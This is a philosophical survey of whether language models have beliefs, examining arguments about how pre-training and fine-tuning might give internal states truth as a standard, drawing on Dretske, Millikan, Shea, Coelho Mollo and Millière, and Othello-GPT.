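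Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, discusses this argument and also rejects any special norms of belief. He accepts that people sometimes have good reasons to adopt one belief rather than another, but traces these reasons to more general values, such as moral or personal ones. For example, a doctor ought to have accurate beliefs about doses because her patients could otherwise die.

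Shah and Velleman can reply that people follow the norm by considering the factual question. People find out whether it would be correct to believe that the museum is open by checking whether it is open. A standard can also apply to someone it doesn't guide. For example, a wrong note is wrong even if the singer can't hear it. Hofweber and his co-authors need only a standard of this kind, since their argument doesn't require a model to consult a rule about belief.

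If the standard doesn't guide belief, it is unclear why it must be part of what makes a state a belief. In *Aiming at Truth*, Glüer and Wikforss examine an alternative that identifies beliefs by their role. Beliefs combine with desires to explain actions. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Assumptions, imaginings and "aliefs" (automatic reactions that may conflict with belief, such as fear on a glass floor known to be safe) can also motivate action. Unlike those states, beliefs are generally sensitive to evidence. If these two features are enough to pick out beliefs, there is no need to add the standard.

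### Judging a state by what it does

Many accounts of belief focus on the role a state currently plays. On a dispositional account, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be disposed to say so, to look there when one wants milk, and to be surprised if there isn't any. Functionalists also consider how evidence produces the state and how the state interacts with other mental states.

Functionalists can accept that every false belief is mistaken. They would say that a state is a belief because of its role, and that the standard of truth applies to it because it is a belief. Hofweber and his co-authors reason in the opposite direction, arguing that a base model's states aren't subject to that standard and so aren't beliefs. If the functionalists are right, a state in a base model could have the role of a belief, and so be subject to the standard of truth, even though training rewarded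 only prediction. Premise 1 would be true, but the argument against belief in base models would fail.

A base model may still lack states with the right role. It might say that the Earth is round when continuing one passage and flat when continuing another, depending on who seems to be writing. Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers more consistent, which strengthens the case for belief on these accounts. That case depends on how the model now behaves and what goes on inside it, so a model with exactly the same weights, produced by accident, would have the same claim to beliefs.

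In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but are less sure that models have stable enough dispositions to act. Because a chatbot acts mostly by producing text, they ask whether its text is consistent enough to be best explained as promoting goals. The chatbot's behaviour in games suggests that its text might be, but they don't consider the evidence decisive.

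Failures need careful interpretation too. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the trouble that language models have had counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, without direct access to its letters, so the mistake is more like a problem with perception than a failure to reason. The paper also criticises attempts to debunk models' mental states by pointing to how the models came about, which often assume, without argument, that this history rules out those states. The argument that base models lack beliefs also relies on training history. Premise 1 doesn't by itself justify this, because it covers what standard a belief must have, not whether training history determines that standard.

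### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this view doesn't require the system to be conscious or to have a particular internal state for each belief.

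Lederman and Mahowald compare this view with "bibliotechnism", the idea that language models, like libraries or photocopiers, pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it derives from someone's use of his name. New sentences can also inherit meaning. If a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the result is false but meaningful.

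Invented names are harder for bibliotechnists to explain. Suppose a model draws a creature out of keyboard characters and calls it "Morvo". Nobody has used that name for that drawing before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. If the model had intentions, we could simply say that it meant the creature it had just drawn. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that *if* interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

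In some versions of interpretationism, truth still helps determine which beliefs to attribute to a system, whether or not training rewarded truth. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the idea that interpreters should make sense of a system against a background of rationality and truth. On this view, an interpreter who concludes that almost all of a system's beliefs are false has probably misunderstood it.

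In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" that something is so if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of a believer. Interpretationists would say that meeting this condition is enough for belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief". A programmer can therefore say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Windows, and predict which commands it will use, without settling whether the model has beliefs.

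One objection is that models are too inconsistent to interpret even in this way. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to justify attributing many quasi-beliefs to a model, even if it has none on some subjects. The term leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are also real beliefs. Two conflicting quasi-beliefs may help to predict what a model will write, but the definition doesn't settle whether holding both is irrational, which is what Hofweber and his co-authors most want to know.

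The accounts have different implications for the two kinds of model:

| Account | Pre-trained model | Fine-tuned model | Does training history matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sets the standard | No beliefs if trained only to predict text | Can have beliefs if training rewarded truth | Yes, it determines the standard |
| Williams's conditions | No beliefs unless it can choose to be insincere | Same test | Not in itself |
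| Regulation for truth plus a truth norm | Beliefs if its states meet both conditions | Same test; truthful ratings may help with regulation | Partly, as a source of regulation |
| Wedgwood's norm | Depends on whether the norm applies to its states | Same test | Left open |
| Aim without a norm | No beliefs if prediction is its only aim | Can have beliefs if it acquires an aim at truth | Only as a source of the aim |
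| Dispositional or functional role | Beliefs if its states have the right role | Same test; greater consistency helps | Only through its effects on that role |
| Interpretationism | Beliefs if they explain its behaviour well | Same test; greater consistency helps | Only through its effects on behaviour |
| Quasi-belief | Quasi-beliefs if its behaviour is interpretable that way | Same test | Only through its effects on behaviour |

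## How training could give an internal state a function

Premise 2 of the fine-tuning argument is that what training selects an internal state for determines what the state is supposed to do. Premise 5 is that selection for truthful answers makes truth part of the state's own standard of correctness. But many processes shape things without giving them anything they are supposed to do. A river deepens its bed, and the deeper bed carries more water, but a bed that silts up isn't defective. The argument therefore needs a reason to think training is different.

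### Objectives, aims and functions

People discussing training use "goal" for three different things. The training objective is the quantity that training changes the weights to increase, such as expected reward minus the penalty for drift. An aim of the whole model is something its behaviour is directed at, as a chess program's moves are directed at checkmate. The function of an internal state is what that state is supposed to do, such as keep track of whether a sentence's subject is singular.

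Training a model on an objective does not guarantee that the model will adopt that objective as its aim, or that any of its internal states will have a matching function. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct answers to multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and the correct answer happens to be the longest option every time. The model learns to pick the longest option and gets full marks. It may contain no state whose function is to track which cities are capitals, even though it was rewarded for correct answers.

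A model's aim can also differ from the functions of its states. A model trained to mislead people would do better if one of its states tracked the truth, because the model could then avoid stating the truth. That state would have the function of tracking truth even though the model aimed at falsehood. In a model that aimed at truth, many states would still have other functions, such as matching verbs to their subjects. Premise 5 is about states, so evidence about the objective or the model's overall aim isn't enough to establish it.

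### Does ChatGPT aim at truth?

Critics sometimes call ChatGPT a "bullshitter" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who knows the truth and leads people away from it. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject this charge and argue that ChatGPT aims at truth.

They begin with two familiar ways of acquiring an aim. Hearts have the aim of circulating blood because of evolution, and an orange juicer has the aim of extracting juice because its designers intended it to. Neither explanation fits ChatGPT well. It has no ancestors and doesn't reproduce. Programmers designed the code that starts the training, but a partly random process produces the weights from more text than anyone could survey. It is therefore hard to see how the programmers' intentions could give those weights an aim.

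Cappelen and Dever propose that a model gets its aims from its "developmental history". During training, they say, weightings that score well carry over into the next round more strongly than those that score badly. They think it would be "unacceptably anthropocentric" to accept that evolutionary feedback creates aims but deny that training feedback does.

Cappelen and Dever assume that the millions of people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say something true. On their account, these intentions produced a largely true body of text, and training on it produced a model that writes largely true text. Many children similarly grow up among people who mostly tell the truth, and learn to talk the same way.

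The weak point in this account is the scoring, because pre-training rewards a model for matching the text, including its common mistakes. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that the norm for a language model's output is plausibility, because models produce plausible falsehoods alongside truths and then make up evidence for the falsehoods. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are irrational and talk nonsense too, yet most theorists still think that people aim at truth. Their reply shows that errors don't rule out an aim at truth, but it gives no reason to think that the model's aim is truth rather than plausibility, since aiming at plausibility would produce the same mix of truths and falsehoods.

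Their case also concerns ChatGPT as a whole. They describe a network "whose states aim to track the truth", but they don't explain how a particular state would acquire the whole network's aim. A part can have a different purpose from the whole, as when a company that aims to make a profit employs a night watchman to guard the door.

### Functions from history

Theories about the functions of parts come mostly from the philosophy of biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes as the dominant view, explains this difference by history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, and the noise didn't help. A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to, because its function depends on what earlier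 hearts did.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed one of the main versions of this theory. In the basic case, a thing has the function of producing an effect if it is a copy of earlier things that produced that effect, and it exists partly because they did. She also allows new things to get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. For example, a chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern is still supposed to match the background because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the background.

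Millikan's point about mechanisms applies to language models. A state that represents the distance between two villages may occur only once, when a user asks about them, so training can't have selected that state. But training could have selected the mechanism that produces states of that kind.

Justin Garson extends the theory to things that don't reproduce. In a developing brain, connections between nerve cells compete, and the brain keeps some and loses others. Garson calls this differential retention and says it is enough for a function. But hard rocks also outlast soft ones on a beach, and nobody thinks a rock's hardness has a function. Garson therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, which rocks on a beach generally don't. On his view, a state in a language model would get its function from whatever led training to keep it rather than its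 competitors.

Nicholas Shea calls an outcome a "task function" of a whole system if it meets two requirements. The system must produce it reliably from different inputs and in different conditions. Evolution or learning from feedback must also have stabilised it, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. If a rat has learned to reach the food in a maze from any corner, reaching the food is one of its task functions. A brain state that correlates with the rat's location represents that location if the correlation helps to explain how the rat gets to the food.

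Fine-tuning could give a model the task function of answering truthfully, provided its answers stay true when users reword their questions. A state inside the model would then represent whatever it correlates with that explains this success. Shea's theory therefore offers a way to work out what a model's states represent from what the model does, unlike Cappelen and Dever's.

### Dretske on recruitment

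Fred Dretske's account, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, fits fine-tuning most closely because it concerns learning within a single individual. It begins with what he calls indication, as when a tree's rings indicate its age, whether or not anyone counts them. Indication can't be mistaken. If a fuel gauge is stuck at half, its needle doesn't indicate how much fuel there is. We call the reading wrong only because the gauge's makers gave it the function of indicating fuel. Dretske wanted to explain how a state in an animal's brain could get such a function without a maker.

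Dretske's answer is that learning gives the state its function. Suppose a young bird eats an orange butterfly, gets sick, and avoids orange butterflies from then on. Before it got sick, seeing orange wings already produced a certain state in its brain, but that state didn't stop it from eating. Now the state makes it turn away. Dretske would say that learning *recruited* the state as a cause of turning away because the state indicated a butterfly that makes birds sick, and that the state thereby acquired the function of indicating such butterflies. If the bird later refuses a harmless butterfly with similar wings, the state misrepresents that butterfly as one that makes birds sick.

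The state's electrical and chemical properties, not what it indicates, explain how it moves the bird's muscles. Dretske thinks that what the state indicated explains why it now leads to turning away. Similarly, a visitor's press explains why a doorbell rings now, while the electrician's work explains why that button rings a bell at all.

For this reason, Dretske treats instinct differently from learning. A moth may dive at the sound of a bat the first time it hears one. Natural selection explains why so many moths have this wiring, but he argues that it doesn't explain why this particular moth has it. The moth's genes explain that, and what its own states indicated played no part. Fine-tuning is more like the bird's learning, because it changes a single network in response to its own answers.

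### What one update does

The reinforcement learning algorithms that developers use for fine-tuning are mostly elaborations of a simple rule, the policy-gradient update. The model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and the training program changes the weights, θ, as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \big(r(x,y) - b\big) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, α is a small number that sets the step size, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward for answers to that prompt. The last term, the gradient, measures how much a slight increase in each weight would raise the log-probability of the answer. The update changes the weights to make the answer more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below. A weight that made no difference to the answer's probability does not change.

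A toy model shows how this can give a state a function. The model answers yes or no when someone asks whether a city is a national capital, and it has two internal states. The capital state is +1 for capitals and −1 for other cities, while the politeness state is +1 whenever the question is polite. The model multiplies each state by a weight, adds the results and uses the logistic function to turn the total into the probability of answering "yes". Both weights start at 0, so the model is guessing at first. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the baseline is 0 (the average reward for guessing), and α is 0.1.

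The first question is polite and asks about Canberra. The model outputs "yes" and receives a reward of 1. The gradient for each weight is 0.5, so both weights rise by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The politeness state has gained as much influence as the capital state, although it had nothing to do with why the answer was right.

The next question is also polite and asks about Sydney. The capital state is now −1 and the politeness state is still +1, so their effects cancel and the model guesses again. It answers no and receives a reward of 1. The capital weight rises to 0.10, and the politeness weight falls back to 0. Wrong guesses would have changed the weights in the same way, because the penalty makes the wrong answer less probable.

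The capital state gained influence because it distinguishes capitals from other cities, and the politeness state lost the influence it had gained because it doesn't distinguish them. This is very like what Dretske describes. The information was already in the model, and the rewards connected it to the answers. In a real model, a state may be spread over many activations, and each update slightly changes billions of weights, so we can rarely point to a single new connection. But we can still ask whether a state gained influence because of the information it carried.

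The update rule also raises a problem for the fine-tuning argument. If a base model already answers every question about capitals correctly, and the baseline is the average reward, then every answer scores the average, so *r* − *b* is zero and these questions don't change any weights. Hofweber and his co-authors say that the states that still influence a model's answers after fine-tuning do so partly because they lead to true ones. That would be false in this case, since the state that tracks capitals would have kept its influence only because training didn't change it.

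They could reply that if the state had led to wrong answers, training would have weakened it. But on historical theories, only what actually happened can give a state a function. The reply is stronger if training on other questions sometimes disturbs the state and rewards for answers about capitals then restore it. Otherwise, fine-tuning does the least to give states a function where the base model was already most accurate.

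### Selection or adjustment?

In a policy-gradient update, the training program calculates which way to move a single set of weights. Cappelen and Dever's description makes training sound more like breeding, with weightings that compete to be passed on. Training may seem only to adjust a network, much as a potter presses a lump of clay into a bowl without selecting among bowls.

Reinforcement learning, however, involves variation. A model might write eight answers to the same prompt, and those that score above the average become more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, others become less probable. This resembles Garson's differential retention, with the model's tendencies to give different answers as the population. Ordinary pre-training doesn't generate and compare answers in this way, because the training text already contains the next token.

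But the variation is in the answers, not in the states that premise 5 is about. Before the model writes its first word, its internal states are the same for all eight attempts, and the answers differ only because the software picks tokens at random. Training selects among the answers and adjusts the internal states that produced them.

On Garson's theory, a state needs competitors to have a function, and some states in a language model may have them. For example, one state might track which cities are national capitals and another which cities are famous, and both might push the model toward answering "yes" when asked if a city is its country's capital. Training on a question about Sydney, which is famous but not Australia's capital, would then strengthen the first state at the expense of the second. It is debatable whether the two states form a population in Garson's sense, since both remain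 in the network and only their influence changes.

Shea's and Dretske's accounts don't require selection among competitors. For Shea, learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome, and for Dretske, a state only has to gain influence because of what it indicates, as the capital state does in the toy model. If either is right, premises 2 and 5 can use "select" in a loose sense that includes adjustment. The riverbed still doesn't qualify, because nothing counts as success or failure when flowing water changes its shape, whereas each update in fine-tuning depends on a score.

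### What the designers wanted

Makers can give things functions by intending them for a purpose. A juicer that has never worked is still for making juice. Developers' intentions might give a model's states their functions in the same way, since people decide what the score rewards. But if those intentions were enough, a developer could give a base model the function of telling the truth just by building it for that purpose. Fine-tuning would then hardly matter, and the argument would lose the contrast between pre-training and fine-tuning that it relies on.

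Developers also rarely know which internal states a model has. They might intend whatever states lead to its answers to be accurate, but that general intention doesn't seem enough to give a state a function. A farmer who knows nothing about genetics might breed sheepdogs from the best herders. If a gene in her dogs now has the function of helping them herd, it has that function because of which dogs she bred, and hoping for good herders would not have given it one.

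Dretske separates states recruited by learning from parts that people install. Engineers connect a thermostat's metal strip to the heating because they know that the strip bends as the temperature changes. What the strip indicates explains the wiring only through the engineers' knowledge, so on Dretske's view its function comes from their purposes. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between the thermostat and the bird. Developers choose what to reward, but an update can strengthen a state that tracks capitals even if nobody knows that the state tracks them.

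Fine-tuning differs from the bird's learning in where the reward comes from. Food and sickness matter to a bird because of its own needs, and Dretske says drives such as hunger help make an outcome rewarding. A language model's reward is a number chosen by people. Someone who thinks a function must serve the system's own needs will conclude that any functions fine-tuning creates serve the developers. The sheepdog example suggests that selection by people can still give a part a function of its own, but those dogs also had needs.

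### The raters' connection to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière use historical theories to argue that a language model's states can be about the world in their own right, not only because people interpret them that way. For this, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so the text carries information about the world. The connection is indirect, but so are many human connections to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet they can still think about it.

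For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference fine-tuning, which includes human feedback training. When raters reward factual accuracy, success depends on facts outside the text. States that help a model give true answers persist because they carry the information those answers require. Such a state misrepresents the world if it later leads to a false answer. A state can have the function of carrying this information even if the model makes many mistakes, because its function depends on what training selected it for. They think rewards for helpfulness work similarly, since advice about a dripping tap is helpful only if it would stop the drip, but they regard factual accuracy as the clearest case. More tentatively, they argue that pre-training alone can sometimes meet the second condition.

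They accept a surprising consequence. If an untrained network's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a fine-tuned model, it would respond to every prompt as that model does, but on their view its states would represent nothing, because they have no history. Even brief fine-tuning would start to give them functions. A dispositional account of belief treats the two networks alike, so anyone who finds it absurd to distinguish them has a reason to reject premise 2.

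Coelho Mollo and Millière claim less than Hofweber and his co-authors, because they don't say that models understand anything or have any conception of truth. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, but nobody would say they have beliefs about edges. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Perhaps such a controller does represent the temperature of a boiler in some minimal way, but if so, having a function that involves the world is very far from having a belief.

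Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, calls the appeal to training history the strongest case available for connecting models' states to the world, but rejects it. He argues that historical theories are convincing for animals without language, whose states evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, since an animal that fails to detect its food goes hungry. Training instead selects a language model for producing adequate language, and its history "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

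A state can still get a function despite this kind of borrowing. A handler trains a dog to find explosives by rewarding it for sitting beside them. The reward depends on the handler knowing where the explosives are, but the dog's brain states still come to indicate explosives. The dog can smell the explosives, though, whereas a language model trained on text depends on people for both its rewards and everything it learns about the world.

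The uranium example answers part of this objection, because it shows that people can think about things they know only from others. But those people have seen and handled other things, such as rocks and metals, which help them make sense of what they hear. A model trained only on text has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this complete dependence on people a substantial difference from the biological case.

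Cojocariu also has a more radical reason for rejecting their argument. He thinks a mind's connection to the world consists in an organism's experience of it. A child already knows cats from seeing and touching them when she learns the word "cat". If he is right, no training on text could connect a model to the world, whatever the raters reward. His view competes with historical theories, and anyone who accepts it will reject premise 2. Even Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best theory of content for artificial networks may be quite different from the best theory for animals.

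### From true answers to true states

Even if training can give states functions, it remains to be shown that states selected for leading to true answers are themselves supposed to be true. A false state can lead to a true answer if a later error cancels it out. For example, a user asks a model how far apart two towns are, and the correct answer is 100 kilometres. An internal state represents the distance as 100 miles. A later step should convert this to about 161 kilometres, but it skips the conversion and writes "100 kilometres", which is correct. A rater who has checked a map prefers this answer to the alternatives, and the update strengthens whatever led to it, including the false state.

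In this case the answer was true only because the state was false. If the state had correctly represented the distance as about 62 miles, the same faulty step would have produced the false answer "62 kilometres". A state can therefore help produce a truthful answer, and gain influence as a result, without being true. If its function were to repeat whatever it did to produce that answer, it would be supposed to misrepresent the distance.

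One reply is that a single lucky answer doesn't explain why training strengthened the mechanism that supplies distances. The model uses that mechanism for thousands of questions, and two errors will rarely cancel out. The mechanism usually led to true answers because the states it produced were true and later steps used them properly, so its function is to produce true states. Like the chameleon's new pattern, the state representing 100 miles gets its standard from the mechanism that produced it, and it fails to meet that standard because it is false.

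But suppose the errors always cancelled out, because the model stored every distance in miles using the number of kilometres, and later steps never converted it. It would then be hard to say why the number stood for miles, since it matches the distance in kilometres and the rest of the model treats it as kilometres. The sensible conclusion is that researchers who labelled the state "100 miles" had misinterpreted it, and that it represents 100 kilometres and is true.

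The reply therefore deals with both occasional and systematic cancelling, but it assumes that the mechanism succeeded because its states were true, though they needn't have been true most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator can be fatal. An alarm can still have the function of signalling a predator, because it helped animals survive when there was one.

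Other states might be useful because they are false. Someone who sets her watch five minutes fast catches more trains. A model might likewise represent all its sources as less reliable than they are, which makes it cautious and keeps it from repeating some falsehoods. Training could strengthen this exaggerated distrust because it leads to more truthful answers, and the explanation would not involve any accurate state. One could instead interpret the state as an instruction to be careful, but then it couldn't be a belief, because instructions aren't true or false.

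The case for premise 5 is stronger when the model uses the same state for many purposes. It might use a stored distance to say how far apart two towns are, to estimate a driving time and to work out which of two towns is nearer. A false distance might lead to a true answer to one of these questions, but probably not to all of them. If training on such varied questions strengthens the mechanism that produces these states, the best explanation is usually that the states are true. Premise 5 is plausible for states like these, but not for every state that contributes to a truthful answer.

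This defence of premise 5 creates a problem elsewhere in the argument. On this defence, a state can acquire truth as its standard because being true was a means to rewarded answers. Hofweber and his co-authors reject the same reasoning for base models, whose accuracy they treat as merely a means to better predictions. They could reply that the rewarded answers are also supposed to be true, so the states and the answers share a standard, whereas a prediction only has to match the text.

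Historical theories don't require a state and the training process to share a standard, though. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping contributes to both. If truth can become a state's standard because it helps produce rewarded answers, it could also become one because it helps produce good predictions. Premise 3 would then be false wherever pre-training strengthened accurate states because their accuracy helped the model predict text.

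## Whether predicting text already requires tracking truth

Premise 3 of the fine-tuning argument is that pre-training selects internal states only for helping a model predict text. Some sceptics say that a system trained this way can't track the truth at all. Hofweber and his co-authors need a weaker claim. They allow that a base model may track the truth, but they hold that a false internal state isn't defective as long as it helps with prediction.

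### Shanahan's sceptical claim

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that when a chatbot is asked which country is south of Rwanda and replies "Burundi", the underlying model is really predicting which words are likely to come next in human writing. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. The model does the same thing when it completes one sentence by saying that Neil Armstrong was first on the Moon and another by saying that Frodo Baggins went back to the Shire, though only the first is a fact about the real world. Shanahan concludes that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts.

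Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, regrets wording that led people to think he was calling chatbots "just" next-token predictors that could never have beliefs. He says he is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, as he had already suggested in a footnote to the original paper. He still finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which does nothing until other software uses it. In his view, the word doesn't apply in its full sense even to a chatbot that converses as well as a person, because the chatbot can't walk over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. He sees less need for caution as systems gain vision, tools and bodies.

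This later view gives premise 3 little support, because that view depends on what a system can do and find out, not on what its training rewarded. The original claim about internal mechanisms would support the premise, but it faces a serious objection.

### The investor and the animal

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that Shanahan infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. A model's output is a prediction about tokens, but tracking the truth could be a good way to make that prediction.

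They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit. Suppose a share costs £100 and will be worth £150 if a drug trial succeeds and £60 if it fails. If she thinks the probability of success is *p*, she expects the share to be worth 150*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which is more than £100 when *p* is above about 44%. So even to pursue profit alone, she needs a view about how likely the trial is to succeed. Decision theory treats all rational choice as combining what an agent believes with what it wants.

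Text can create a similar need. Take the passage "Mia put the key in the drawer. Sam moved it to the jar. The key is now in the". A model that tracks the key might give "jar" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. A model that registers only that the passage mentions a drawer and a jar might give each 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Pre-training would favour the first model, although the loss contains no term for the key's location.

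The investor comparison shows that someone can have beliefs while wanting only profit, but not that pursuing profit could create beliefs, since the investor already had them. Levinstein and Herrmann's comparison with evolution is more useful because evolution began without any believers. Natural selection favours reproduction, and accurate beliefs help animals to survive and reproduce. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that creatures that keep drawing the wrong lessons from experience tend to die before they breed. If selection for reproduction produced believers, training a model to predict text might do so too.

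Levinstein and Herrmann don't say that predicting text must involve tracking truth. Some environments put little pressure on animals to have accurate beliefs, and misjudging the stakes in dealings with others can even be an advantage. In other environments, creatures do better without beliefs. For example, a fish whose food is always upstream can swim upstream without learning where food is. A language model can also predict some text without tracking truth, such as by completing "Twinkle, twinkle" from the words alone. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question. They also leave open whether these models predict text by using anything that deserves to be called a model of the world.

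### A false picture that predicts better

Hofweber and his co-authors accept that a true picture of the world will probably help a model predict text, but they argue that a false one might help more. An inaccurate but simpler picture could be the most efficient way to learn the training text, and it would still serve the function that pre-training selected it for.

For example, physics problems in school textbooks usually ignore air resistance. A model might predict the worked answers by representing objects as if they fell without air. It could instead represent the air accurately and then work out that the problem leaves it out, but that would take more computation to reach the same predictions. The simpler representation is false, but it works for predicting textbooks.

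This example is convincing for states that help *because* they leave out part of the truth, but it doesn't show that truth is never the standard for a state in a base model. The state that tracks Mia's key helps because it is accurate. On historical theories of function, a state's function depends on why training actually strengthened it, not on whether a false state could have done better in some other case.

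If the example showed that truth isn't the standard for any state shaped by prediction, the same reasoning would rule out truth as the standard for human beliefs shaped by natural selection, which is too strong a conclusion. Evolution could also have favoured false but simple pictures of the world, and sometimes did. Hofweber and his co-authors could avoid this conclusion by saying that human beliefs get their standard from something other than selection. But then selection wouldn't determine what a state is supposed to do, and they would have to give up premise 2.

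They do accept that pre-training can produce beliefs if developers chose the text because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough. Suppose one company collects a million sentences because they are true, and another collects the same million because they are short. If the companies train identical models in the same way, the trained models will have identical weights, but on this view only the first company's model could have beliefs. The only difference would be the companies' purposes, which seem too general to give particular states of a model a function.

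### What a model can learn from lists of moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case where predicting text seems to require an accurate picture of something other than text. In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game transcript lists only the squares where players place their discs, so to work out which moves are legal, a reader has to track who holds every square as the colours change.

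Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on transcripts of Othello games, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They found evidence that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the "proximate" function of such a model. They suggest that it can also acquire the "ultimate" function of predicting legal moves, because learning the game is the most efficient way to predict the tokens. If it does, an internal state that represents a white disc as black misrepresents the board.

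One objection is that this "world" consists only of the rules of a game. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that discs and board positions aren't words, so a state that tracks them is about something outside language. A more serious limitation is that Othello transcripts are unusually good data for learning the state of the board. The moves follow the rules, so a mistake about the board will often lead to a bad prediction. Writers of ordinary text make mistakes, tell lies and invent stories, so predicting their text well sometimes means predicting false statements. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument is most plausible for tightly constrained subjects such as board games.

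Geography may be an intermediate case. In experiments that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, researchers used language models' internal states to recover the coordinates of cities with better than chance accuracy, and to tell whether two countries shared a border. Larger models did better. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such a match is enough for a state to represent a place, because it is easy to find some correspondence between almost any two sets of things. The match would matter more if training had strengthened the states because the match helped the model predict text about those places. This is plausible, but harder to show than in Othello.

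Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt could set a standard without any fine-tuning. A user might give a model several colour names with their numerical codes and ask for the code for cyan, and the right answer depends on the colour. But the examples leave the model's weights unchanged, and nothing rewards the states that lead to a correct answer, so it is less clear that the prompt gives any state a function. They also concede that any standard set this way disappears when the exchange ends.

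### A dilemma about truth as a means

Together, these arguments suggest a dilemma for Hofweber and his co-authors about whether a state can have truth as its standard because being true helped to achieve something else.

If training can make truth the standard for a model's internal states, pre-training has already done so for any state it strengthened for being accurate, such as the states that track the board in Othello-GPT. If those states also meet the other requirements for belief, a base model has beliefs without any training on human feedback.

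If it can't, fine-tuning faces the same difficulty as pre-training, because the reinforcement learning algorithm raises a score and favors true answers only when they score well. Imagine that a model represents the date of an ancient battle as certain, although historians dispute it, and that the reward model scores the resulting confident answers higher. The representation is false but increases the reward, so it isn't defective, for the same reason that the false picture of falling objects wasn't. There would then be no more reason to attribute beliefs to fine-tuned models than to base models.

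The second answer is hard to accept in general. A clockmaker who cares only about money still makes clocks that are supposed to show the right time, and a clock that runs slow is defective even if it sells well. Human beliefs are another counterexample if natural selection made truth their standard, since selection favors true beliefs only when they help survival and reproduction. So it is more plausible that truth can be a standard even when it is a means to something else. In that case, Premise 3 needs support from some other difference between pre-training and fine-tuning.

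### Rewarding truth itself

Fine-tuning may differ from pre-training because its reward can depend on truth. The pre-training loss depends only on which token came next. In fine-tuning, a developer could write a program that gives a model 1 point for the correct answer to a sum and 0 for any other answer. A false answer would then earn the point only if the program had a mistake in it.

This difference is real, but it matters less for human feedback than for rewards checked against the world, because with human feedback, truth affects the score only through the raters' choices.

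Even with a perfect arithmetic checker, training rewards a true internal state only if it improves an answer. Defenders of premise 3 must therefore say that a state can get its standard of correctness by helping to produce true answers, but not by helping to produce accurate predictions. Hearts are supposed to pump blood even though natural selection favours reproduction, so a part can have a standard that differs from what the selection process favours. These defenders would need to explain why the same isn't true of beliefs.

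### A difference of degree

Alternatively, truth may matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, even if it is a means in both stages. Suppose that 60% of the passages that discuss some question give a popular wrong answer and 40% give the right one. A model minimises its average loss, at 0.67, by giving these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it gave the right answer 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, its loss would rise to 1.82. But a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one would favour the second pair of probabilities, which would earn 0.95 on average, compared with 0.4 for the first.

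So pre-training can penalise a model for giving the right answer, at least where errors are common. But this calculation covers only what the model writes. The model might still represent the right answer internally, perhaps because this helps it predict more careful authors, and then write the popular wrong one.

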